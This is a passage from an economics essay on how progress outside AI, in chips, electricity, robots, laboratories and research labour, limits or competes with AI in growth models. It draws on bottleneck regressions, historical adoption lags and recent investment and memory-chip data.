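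The equation also gives implausible results for very fast technologies. Faster progress in one supplier raises both the average and the variance, and with these coefficients the harm from the variance exceeds the benefit from the average once that supplier is about 54 points ahead of the average over five years. The computer industry, whose TFP has grown 12.8% a year since 1987, is slightly past that point. Taken literally, the equation implies that better computers slow down the industries that buy them, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' own theory a better input always helps. The equation was fitted to ordinary differences between industries, so it is a poor guide to AI, which may progress much faster than other technologies.

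### The objection from better data

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object that the productivity data behind the estimate look very different from other datasets. In those datasets, US TFP growth slows after the early 1970s, speeds up in the mid-1990s and slows again in the mid-2000s. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore set out to explain slow growth in a decade that mostly falls within the speedup. Computers were improving very quickly in those years, so the timing, if anything, suggests that rapid progress in one technology raises growth across the economy.

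Fernald and Piga then repeated the analysis with higher-quality data that divide the economy into fewer industries. The result reversed, and unbalanced progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. This could happen if firms can design around a poor component. A camera maker with cheap computing power, for example, can use software to correct the faults of a mediocre lens.

The reversal more likely comes from how the datasets measure productivity than from the broader industry categories. Broad categories could hide a bottleneck such as batteries inside a larger group, but Acemoglu and colleagues report that their US result survives when they merge their industries into 30 groups, and they find a similar effect across nine countries with equally broad categories. Fernald and Piga did find some faults in the original data whose correction strengthens the result, so better measurement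 does not always weaken it.

Productivity in these industries is hard to measure. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that standard data understate TFP growth by 1.4 percentage points in durable manufacturing but by only 0.3 points in nondurable manufacturing, because official price indexes miss some of the improvement in rapidly changing products. A firm that buys many electronic parts probably makes rapidly changing products itself. If the statistics miss part of that firm's progress, uneven progress among its suppliers will appear to have slowed its productivity growth even when it did not.

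Fernald and Piga conclude that the harm from unbalanced innovation is "an intriguing conjecture" but unproven, which seems right. Missing parts certainly delay individual products. It is unknown whether such delays slow growth across a whole economy, and a modeller has no good basis for subtracting a fixed amount from projected growth just because AI is ahead of other technologies.

### Would growth take off once the laggards catch up?

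Acemoglu and colleagues predict that aggregate productivity will rise sharply when lagging industries speed up, a prediction they call "perhaps even rash." In the drone example, if chips keep improving by 60% every five years and batteries begin to match them, the contribution to the drone maker's growth rises from 18 points to 49. AI that made battery research as fast as chip research would have this effect, and a model that held battery technology fixed would leave it out entirely.

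The prediction rests more on the theory than on the regression. The theory concerns levels of technology, while the regression uses growth rates, because economists cannot meaningfully compare the level of TFP in chips with the level in batteries. If chips stop improving and batteries then catch up, the two technologies end up in balance, but the equation counts the catch-up as a new imbalance and again gives 18 points. Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether such reversals distort their estimate and found little change in the coefficient on variance. They did not test the takeoff itself, which they leave to be seen over time.

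The regression also covers a period when people made the inventions. AI that can invent missing components might reduce the variance by speeding up lagging fields, or reduce the harm from a given variance by finding ways around bad components. But it might also help already digital fields the most and widen the gap. The estimates don't show which is more likely, or where researchers turn when one sector lags. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make them worse.

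### How long earlier complements took

Case histories show more directly how long a missing invention can delay other technologies. Chemists invented the lithium-ion battery in 1973 and improved it during the 1980s. Yet the first Toyota Prius, in 1997, still relied mainly on a petrol engine, because its nickel-based battery could supply only supplementary power. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (2023), batteries held back the car industry for more than a decade. Lithium-ion cells later made mass-produced electric cars possible, along with drones, which few people had foreseen. Earlier progress in motors and control software became more valuable once good batteries arrived.

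Acemoglu and colleagues describe similar cases involving satellite navigation and the transistor, which replaced bulky vacuum tubes. They chose cases in which the missing invention eventually arrived, so these examples provide little evidence about how long a typical bottleneck lasts or how many are never resolved.

Electricity is the classic example of delay, which the economic historian Paul David drew attention to in 1990. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half. Steam-age factories ran all their machines from long rotating shafts, and owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the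 work and build lighter, single-storey factories. TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year between 1899 and 1919, then by about 5% a year in the 1920s.

Computers followed a similar course. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, but US output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew by about 3% a year until 2004, before slowing again. Missing complements are one explanation for the delay, but computers in the 1980s were also too small a part of the capital stock to affect national productivity much, however well firms used them.

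Some of the gains from computers may have arrived earlier than the statistics show. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time retraining and redesigning their work. This is an investment, but the statistics record its cost and not the asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and rises above it later, when the firm benefits from the uncounted asset. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put US TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

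AI might shorten such delays by inventing complements sooner. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat knowledge of how to organise work around AI as a form of capital that firms have to build before they benefit from AI. They also point out that coordination is a task, and that AI can increasingly do parts of it, such as monitoring supplies or summarising how a business is performing. If so, AI could help produce the complement that firms lacked when they adopted computers.

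However, electrification took decades mainly because it required new buildings. AI could have designed the single-storey factory quickly, but owners would still have had to build it, and many would have waited until the old one wore out. At the depreciation rates in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, half of today's equipment would wear out in a little over six years, and half of today's buildings in about 24. These times are only a rough guide to the pace of replacement, because firms would scrap old capital sooner if the new kind were much better. But they suggest that AI that needs new machines could spread several times faster than AI that needs new buildings.

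### The Cleveland Fed's estimate

Luduvice and Pinheiro, who also estimated whether AI capital replaces other inputs or depends on them, find that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. The price of information technology fell by 77% over the same length of time, from 1990 to 2001. AI hardware has therefore outpaced other technology by even more than computers did during their own boom.

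In their production function, college-educated workers and ordinary equipment first combine into a single input, C, which then combines with AI capital, K_AI:

(0.976 × C^λ + 0.024 × K_AI^λ)^(1/λ)

They measure each input relative to its average over the sample. Their estimate of λ is −0.118, which gives an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−λ), of 0.89. This is below one, so AI capital complements the combination of skilled workers and equipment.

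Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI capital is only a weak complement to other inputs. If AI capital became unlimited and nothing else changed, output in their model would rise by about 12%. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, the gain would be about half a percent. Luduvice and Pinheiro report that the margin of error on λ grows about fourfold when they allow for uncertainty in the returns and profits they had taken as given. The elasticity could then plausibly lie between 0.84 and 0.96, and the gain from unlimited AI capital between 7% and about 40%.

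The data are a bigger problem. The record of AI chips is short, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used investment in computers and related equipment instead. The conditions that identify λ apply only from 2013, and for most of the years since, few of those computers ran anything like today's AI, so the elasticity mostly describes how firms have used computer hardware. Bontadini and colleagues raise two further problems with estimates of this kind. A handful of leading AI developers account for most of the investment, so the figures may reflect their behaviour rather than that of ordinary firms. Firms that are still learning to organise work around AI also respond less to falling prices than they eventually will, which makes AI look harder to substitute for other inputs than it is in the long run.

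The model combines skilled workers and equipment before it adds AI, so the estimate cannot show whether AI depends on the workers or the equipment. This matters for forecasts because better AI may relieve a shortage of skilled workers by doing their work, but someone would still have to build any missing equipment.

Luduvice and Pinheiro's simulations show that AI can also be the scarce input that holds back other technologies. Halving the price of AI capital raises output by 1% in the long run. Doubling the weight on AI in the production function lowers output by 1.9%, because the economy then relies more on an input it has very little of. This fall is somewhat artificial, since firms that could choose would not adopt a method that made them less productive. When both changes happen together, output stays almost the same, although their separate effects add up to a fall of 0.9%. This interaction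 is not evidence that AI is a complement, because it is about as large when Luduvice and Pinheiro set the elasticity above one.

None of these simulations includes invention by AI. General productivity and the price of ordinary equipment stay fixed however much AI capital the economy has, although an AI that designed better machine tools would make equipment cheaper. The figure of 0.89 describes how well AI hardware can substitute for today's skilled workers and machines, and does not depend on how quickly AI could invent new machines.

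## What AI needs from chips, energy, robots and laboratories

An elasticity for the whole economy doesn't identify which technologies AI depends on or how quickly people could improve them. AI needs factories to make its chips and power stations to run them. For most work away from a computer, it also needs robots or laboratories. GATE assumes nearly all of this is available, and the resulting error varies considerably by technology.

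### Chips

Chip factories rely on progress in many other industries. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, chemical companies supply extremely pure materials, and memory makers stack high-bandwidth memory next to the processor to keep it supplied with data. With all of these available, AI hardware has improved fast. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips do about 2.5 times as much work as its older H100, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

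US export controls cut Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, off from some of these suppliers. Its Ascend 910C chip has about three quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Imports could relieve the shortage quickly. Three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

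Making the chips at home is harder, because China is short of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, while Huawei remains on an older generation of manufacturing. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power, which falls by only about half even though its lead in memory shrinks nearly sevenfold. Huawei hopes to get round its manufacturing problem by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind won't arrive until 2030.

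Replacing a missing technology takes a long time, even with money and skilled engineers. Nvidia can buy both lithography and memory, so neither is necessarily holding back AI worldwide. But GATE's high returns to hardware research may hold only as long as both keep improving.

AI can help with chip design, which engineers do mostly on computers. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can write and test software thousands of times without any physical process, but testing a chip or a drug requires one. Factories take months to turn a new design into a chip. Once AI has made design quick, manufacturing time limits how fast better AI can lead to better chips, and better chips to better AI.

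### Energy

China is also a good test of how far plentiful electricity can make up for scarce chips. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes how the country's large-scale construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and a little over 24 in China.

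Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, running on 170 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Inefficient chips explain only part of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* put Huawei's 2025 server system at about 2.3 times less efficient than Nvidia's. If Horinger matched Nvidia's efficiency, it would have the equivalent of about 186,000 H100s on the same power, still a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power. About a quarter of the racks in the Horinger area reportedly stand empty, which also suggests that electricity does not limit the site.

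Horinger's energy efficiency may not improve either. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power use to double by early 2028 while its computing power rises by only 74%. It would then do less computing per megawatt than it does today, at least when counting only 8-bit operations. Energy efficiency depends on chip manufacturing, so a country that falls behind in making chips also falls behind in energy efficiency.

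Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, but extra chips can't make up for a lack of power stations. Horinger's buildings and chips cost about $6.4 billion. If they last five years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power accounts for about a tenth of the annual cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 10%. A modeller who looked only at cost shares could therefore underestimate how much a shortage of power stations would limit AI.

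The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months, which is growth of about 130% a year. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, AI's electricity use would have to grow by about 64% a year for computing power to keep up that pace. Data centres can manage that for a while by taking a larger share of the total, but eventually electricity supply has to grow as fast. AI could design better power plants and run grids more efficiently, but someone still has to build the plants. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes an optimistic scenario in which AI and robots increasingly do the building, and even then electricity generation takes about four years to double. If AI's share of electricity stayed constant, computing power could then grow by only about 67% a year. A growth model has to include electricity supply to capture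 this slowdown.

### Robots

Figures for remote work from Jones and Tonetti and from Benzell suggest that between half and three quarters of all work needs a person or a machine on site. In GATE, computing power can do all of that work without robots.

Price is no longer an obvious obstacle. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. It would still be a good investment if it worked only 40 hours a week at half a person's speed, because it would pay for itself in about a year, not counting maintenance.

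It is less clear what the robots can do. Today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and AI is speeding up progress on such skills because methods that worked for language and vision also work for controlling arms and grippers. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, from handling radioactive material to performing surgery, and amputees farm and weld with prostheses that have only two rigid fingers. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, considers ordinary hardware engineering the main constraint on robots.

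Binder's examples show that a simple machine can do difficult work if it is controlled well. But engineers built many of those machines for particular jobs, and the expense was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. A better test would be to have an experienced electrician operate a $20,000 robot by remote control for a week. If the electrician could not do a task with the robot, better AI alone probably could not do it either.

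If the hardware is good enough, robot production could grow quickly. Binder expects it to rise from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI becoming able to do all cognitive work. Thirty million robots working around the clock could supply as many hours as 126 million full-time workers. In a model that leaves out the need for robots, the gains from automating physical work arrive at least those few years too early, and much earlier still if the hardware is not ready.

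### Laboratories and clinical trials

The drug rentosertib shows how much research happens outside a computer. It was developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. AI software identified the target protein and designed the molecule. The developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says it usually reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. For rentosertib, finding the candidate took 18 months, and the first human tests were finished 30 months after the project began, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

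After that, progress depended on how long clinical trials take. In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. But the 60-milligram group had only 18 patients, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years. The Phase 3 trial, in which Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in September 2026, is due to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Doctors want to know what happens to a patient's lungs over a year, and observing that would take a year even if the idea for the drug had cost nothing.

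Suppose finding a candidate normally takes three years, and trials and approval take another eight. Cutting the search to 15 months would shorten the whole process by 16%. Even an instant search would shorten it by only 27%.

A long trial delays each drug, but it does not determine how many drugs arrive each year. If AI made candidates twice as likely to succeed, the same number of trials would eventually yield twice as many drugs. Hospitals could also run more trials at once if they had the patients and staff. A modeller should therefore account for both the resources trials use and the time they take. The delay matters most in a feedback loop, where each discovery is supposed to speed up the next.

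The same arithmetic applies to any research process that AI speeds up unevenly. Suppose AI does the work that takes up 70% of the time ten times as fast and leaves the other 30% unchanged. The process then takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its former time, so it is 2.7 times as fast. If better laboratory equipment also doubles the speed of the remaining work, the time falls to 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22, and the process is 4.5 times as fast. No further improvement in AI alone could match this, because even infinitely fast AI with the old equipment would make the process only 3.3 times as fast.

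Models that set the elasticity of substitution between research tasks to one, such as the model by Davidson and colleagues, leave out this limit. In these models, a tenfold gain on 70% of tasks makes research 5 times as productive instead of 2.7, and research productivity rises without bound as AI improves. Technology improves by less than research does. If returns to research are one third, multiplying research by 2.7 eventually improves technology by 39%, and multiplying it by 4.5 improves technology by 66%.

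Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a fuller account of such bottlenecks. Jones, who has written with Charles Jones on AI and growth, models the rate of progress in a field as

progress = constant × (∫ r_j^θ dj)^(1/θ)

where r_j is the amount of work done on research task j and θ is negative, so that every task is essential. He takes θ to be about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to an elasticity of one half. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−s)². About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Infinitely good machines in all those uses would make progress 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and materials, which intelligence can't replace. If AI can do only half of it, the factor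 is 1.44.

These limits are looser than those from adding up time, because a laboratory in this model can move its budget to whatever is still slow. In the 70% example, if the shares refer to spending instead of time, a tenfold gain makes progress 3.7 times as fast, and infinitely good AI makes it 11 times as fast. The spending calculation is right if money can speed up the slow steps, for example by buying a second microscope, and the time calculation is right if those steps take a fixed time, such as 52 weeks.

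Progress speeds up far more when AI also takes over tasks from people. With θ at −1, infinitely good AI would make progress 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of researchers' current tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of those tasks, however good it is at them. Mathematics and software design might therefore speed up enormously while drug development and particle physics do not. Benjamin Jones adds that the slow fields would then also hold back economic growth, because the economy needs what they produce.

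The value of −1 comes from research by Ahmadpoor and Jones on how the mix of people in a team affects its results, across hundreds of fields. It may not apply to machines. Jones supports the value by noting that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy a million times better. That is good evidence against a high elasticity for narrow tools. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do many research tasks at once, for which the share of tasks matters more than θ.

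### Could AI supply what it lacks?

Optimists reply that people make power stations, robots and laboratories, and that AI with robots could make them too. Binder tried to estimate how fast, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each one uses. If robots replaced all the workers, this economy could produce every input it needs, including more robots. Binder finds that, with no new technology, it could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow this growth.

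The earlier example of full automation, Y = A × K, grew only 3.3% a year, far slower than Binder's economy, mostly because people in it saved just a quarter of output. If they had saved all of it, growth would have been 28%. Binder's economy grows faster still, probably because it builds mainly factories and machines, which yield more output per dollar than houses and offices. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder expects rivalry between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high, although Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. He measures physical output rather than GDP, so his figures are not directly comparable with the forecasters' threshold of 30% a year.

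Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

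Others at Forethought, a research group, consider much faster growth. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for output doubling every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that can copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year, the number would be doubling every week after about two years at the fast end of that range and ten years at the slow end.

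One reader of the essay doubted that solar-powered factories could copy themselves so quickly, because of the energy involved. Suppose a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make and install it. An economy that ran on such panels, and used all its energy to make more of them, could double no faster than every eight months. To double every week, it would need panels that generated that much energy in ten days.

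Construction time matters too, though less than one might expect. If an economy would grow at rate g with no delays, and every new factory takes T years to build, its actual growth rate r satisfies

r × e^(rT) = g

An economy that could otherwise double every year would double every two years if everything took two years to build. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation. Machines take less time than buildings, so Binder's figure of well under two years is reasonable if the robots work as he supposes.

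The argument depends more on the assumption that robots can do everything. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. But not all of those workers would be good at the remaining task, particularly if it were surgery or repairing the robots. If production doubled every year, it would also reach that limit in a little over four years, leaving little time to automate the work that had proved hardest.

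## When AI and other technologies compete

An economy that builds power stations and robots for AI has to take the steel, engineers and savings from other uses. Until production has grown enough to meet all these demands, AI can slow progress in technologies it will later need. Other technologies can also compete with AI by doing the same job, or by making human workers too productive for a machine to replace.

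### Money and builders

In the third quarter of 2026, US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, while housing investment fell 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres crowded out home building. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) attributes the fall in housing to high mortgage rates. Both explanations could be right if AI spending has raised interest rates.

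In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), firms want more AI capital when AI improves. Their demand raises the return on every kind of capital and moves investment away from ordinary buildings and machines, although total output still rises. Fortune (2025) reported another way AI might crowd out other investment, in which announcements of AI spending raise share prices and the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would.

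AI's effect on interest rates is disputed. The rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point over the past year. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) describes the usual view that AI caused most of the rise, but suspects that investors may simply expect a higher Federal Reserve rate. Baker considers physical resources more important. Businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

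Not building a warehouse reduces the capital stock, K, but not TFP, so none of this shows that people are inventing less. US spending on research and development rose at an annual rate of 7.5% in the same quarter, but that figure includes research on AI. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) reports a more worrying result, using companies' quarterly calls with investors to judge their optimism. Among listed US firms, the growth in capital spending and research came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI, so research at the other firms, taken together, was not growing. However, large companies that are positive about AI may also be developing new drugs or aircraft.

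### Venture capital

Venture capitalists fund young companies, many of them built around a new technology. According to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), AI companies received 86% of US venture funding in the first half of 2026. The last row of the table uses later figures from NVCA, the industry's trade association. The right-hand column is total funding minus AI funding.

| Period | AI companies | All other companies |
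|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $38 billion | $118 billion |
| 2021 | $121 billion | $237 billion |
| 2023 | $71 billion | $96 billion |
| 2025 | $209 billion | $110 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $427 billion | $89 billion |

Funding outside AI fell by 60% between 2021 and 2023. That money did not go to AI companies, whose own funding fell by 42%, and the end of very low interest rates is a likelier cause. Over the next two years, AI funding tripled and other funding rose by 15%, before inflation. AI's share has therefore soared more because of new money for AI than because of cuts elsewhere. Other funding might still have recovered further without AI. At its pace in the first nine months of 2026, funding outside AI would end the year at about its 2019 level before inflation, and well below it after inflation.

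The label "AI company" also covers a wide range of businesses. PitchBook lists AI among the fields of Stripe, which handles payments, and Anduril, which makes drones, so some of the money counted as AI investment probably pays for motors and airframes. Investors are also funding technologies that AI needs. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), the robotics, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised at least $10 billion worldwide in the third quarter.

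### Researchers

Training more researchers takes longer than raising more money. The Richmond Fed sees some evidence that AI spending crowds out other activity, and cites a 2025 paper on young AI researchers from universities in Denmark and France. But the people chemistry or battery research could lose are those who don't yet work on AI, so a better test would count the students and scientists who move to AI from other fields.

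If AI drew away a tenth of the researchers in all other fields for ten years, technology outside AI would improve by 14.6% over the decade instead of 16.1%, assuming returns to research of one third, a λ of one and normal technological progress of 1.5% a year. If the researchers came back after the decade, half of the shortfall would disappear in about 15 years, because the discoveries they had missed would be relatively easy to make. This loss is much smaller than the error in a model that assumes no progress outside AI.

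The loss would be larger if the people who left were the best in their fields, which is plausible given what AI companies pay. It would also be larger if they all came from one field that AI depends on, such as power engineering.

### Memory chips

Memory chips are the most visible case of AI taking a resource from other products. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December 2026 forecast by the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half the capacity for making the two main kinds of memory chip. IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by nearly a quarter between 2025 and 2027, and the average phone price to rise by half, to $682.

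The rise in the average phone price exaggerates how much individual phones' prices will rise. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that losing the cheapest models raises the average even if no price changes. Phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments in 2025, and IDC's forecast implies 19% in 2027. If those phones cost $130 on average, that shift alone would raise the average price by nearly 30%. But IDC also expects every major brand to charge 10–30% more, so higher prices on individual phones account for much of the increase.

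Higher prices and fewer phones make people poorer, particularly those who can afford only the cheapest models, but the forecast contains no sign that phone makers are inventing less. IDC expects their revenue to rise slightly in 2027, although memory suppliers will probably take more of it. Research outside AI bears some of the cost because laboratories also buy computers. According to Baker, prices for computers and related equipment had been falling but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

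Companies also have a strong reason to end a shortage this severe. In August, IDC (2026) reported that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year. But new factories take time, and IDC (2026) had already warned in February that extra capacity and smaller Chinese suppliers would not make much difference soon. It now expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, about three years after it began, with the new supply going first to AI and servers.

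### Doing the same job

AI and other technologies would compete even if money and memory were unlimited. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm picks the cheapest procedure for each task, so AI is worth only what it saves compared with the next-best procedure.

Suppose it costs an insurer $100 to process a claim by hand, $40 with good conventional software and $20 with AI. AI saves $80 a claim if nobody has written the software, but only $20 if the insurer already uses it. Similarly, AI that diagnoses a disease early is worth much less once a vaccine prevents most cases.

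Better conventional technology reduces AI's contribution here, but not output. The claim ends up costing $20 to process with or without the earlier software, and the insurer that bought the software starts saving sooner. A model that held conventional software fixed would forecast the final cost correctly but overstate AI's contribution fourfold. The reverse is true when slow-improving tasks limit output.

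The overlap is also limited to particular tasks. Claims software can't write an advertisement or plan a drug trial, and cheaper claims processing leaves the insurer with more to spend on work for which AI may have no competitor. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, procedures are perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks are complements. A production function with only capital, labour and one elasticity between them can represent just one of these relationships at a time. AI and conventional software can therefore compete in every insurance office and still be complements in the economy as a whole.

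### When a machine replaces a worker

A technology can also compete with AI by helping the people whom AI would replace. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives task i to a machine when

m_i / r ≥ n_i / w

where r is the cost of using a machine, w is the wage, and m_i and n_i are again the amounts that one machine and one worker get done. Each side is the amount of work that a dollar buys.

Suppose a factory can inspect circuit boards with either a worker or an AI-controlled machine. The worker costs $30 an hour and checks 10 boards in that time, or $3 a board. The machine costs $20 an hour and checks four, or $5 a board. If the machine gets 8% faster every year, it matches the worker's cost per board after 6.6 years and takes over. The table shows how progress in other technology changes that date.

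| What else happens | Years until the machine takes over |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 |
| A cheap new tool makes inspectors 50% more productive | 11.9 |
| Better motors make the machine 25% more productive | 3.7 |
| Better tools in other jobs raise all wages by 20% | 4.3 |
| Better tools make every worker 50% more productive, and wages rise by 50% | 6.6 |

The inspectors' tool delays automation by more than five years. But a tool has this effect only if it helps with inspection more than with other tasks. When all workers become more productive, employers compete for them and wages rise, so a dollar buys no more inspection than before. If workers become more productive only in other jobs, inspectors can earn more elsewhere, so the factory has to pay them more and automates sooner. For example, a better drill for electricians might speed up the automation of circuit-board inspection.

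This kind of delay does not make the factory worse off, because inspectors with the new tool check boards for $2 each from the first day, and the machine takes 11.9 years to match that cost. A modeller who treated slower automation as slower growth would draw the opposite of the right conclusion from this example. Jones and Tonetti also assume that tasks never move back from machines to people. This seems reasonable over decades, but it rules out a tool good enough to return a task to people.

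The example assumes that the machine improves by 8% a year. If the factory waits five more years to buy, the machine's maker loses five years of sales and has less reason to improve it. The tool could then do some harm in the long run, depending on what the maker's engineers work on instead.

### Where research goes

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed a theory of directed technical change to explain why inventors improve some technologies faster than others. In this theory, inventors pursue profit. An invention earns more if it helps produce something scarce, because scarce things have high prices. It also earns more if it helps produce something made in large quantities, because more producers will buy the invention.

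In a simplified version, an inventor's reward is proportional to the revenue of the sector that uses the invention. Let A be the output of AI and B the output of all other technology, with equal weights in production and an elasticity of substitution σ between them. AI's revenue divided by the other sector's revenue is then

(A / B)^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose A is four times B. If the elasticity σ is two, AI output sells for half the price of the other sector's output. The AI sector sells four times as much, so it earns twice the revenue, and inventors earn more by improving AI further. If σ is one half, AI output sells for a sixteenth of the other sector's price. The AI sector then earns a quarter of the other sector's revenue, and inventors earn more by improving the other sector. If σ is one, the two rewards are equal.

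When AI can easily substitute for other technologies, research concentrates on AI and the others fall further behind. Growth can continue because AI does their work, so leaving non-AI progress out of a model matters less over time. The danger is that AI's head start attracts research even where another technology had better prospects. But this account applies only to work that AI can do. Once AI has taken over that work, what remains is work for which it is a poor substitute.

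When AI and other technologies are hard to substitute for each other, research shifts to whichever is behind until both advance at similar rates. A model that holds non-AI technology fixed then projects too little growth, because it assumes that nobody responds as bottlenecks become more profitable to fix.

But a large reward does not guarantee a discovery. If a field has returns to research of one third, making its technology a thousand times better takes a billion times as much research. With returns of 5, as in chips, it takes only four times as much. Progress is often hard in the fields that lag, so even a large increase in research may not close the gap. The evidence on lagging industries is inconclusive about how often markets clear such bottlenecks.

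Heavy investment in AI is only weak evidence that AI and other technologies are easy substitutes. Investors care about how quickly research produces results as well as how much those results sell for, and AI has been improving very fast. They are also betting that AI will take over work it can't do today, which would enlarge its market however easily the two substitute for each other. The memory shortage is more consistent with their being poor substitutes, since the price of memory, a scarce complement to AI, more than quadrupled and suppliers are adding capacity.

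### From rivals to complements

AI can compete with other technologies for scarce inputs now and still help them later if the supply of those inputs can grow. People can build more memory factories and power stations, so competition for memory chips and electricity should ease, although booming AI demand may keep exceeding the new supply. Investment can't expand the supply of human researchers in the same way, so competition for them eases only if AI does part of their work.

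Suppose AI permanently draws a tenth of researchers away from other fields. With returns to research of one third, technology in those fields eventually falls 3.5% below its old path if the remaining researchers become no more productive. If AI makes them 11% more productive, the loss disappears, and if it makes them 25% more productive, technology ends up 4% above the old path. The productivity gain needed to break even is small, but the losses start when the researchers leave, while the gains may take years to arrive.

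So far, AI has used more resources than it has returned. Lenzu (2026), in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, notes that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. That is normal early in a large investment and is weak evidence about the eventual return. If AI stopped improving, which the Richmond Fed considers possible, other industries could still use the new power stations and memory factories, but people would have gained nothing by postponing other research to build AI.

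## How to include non-AI technology in a growth model

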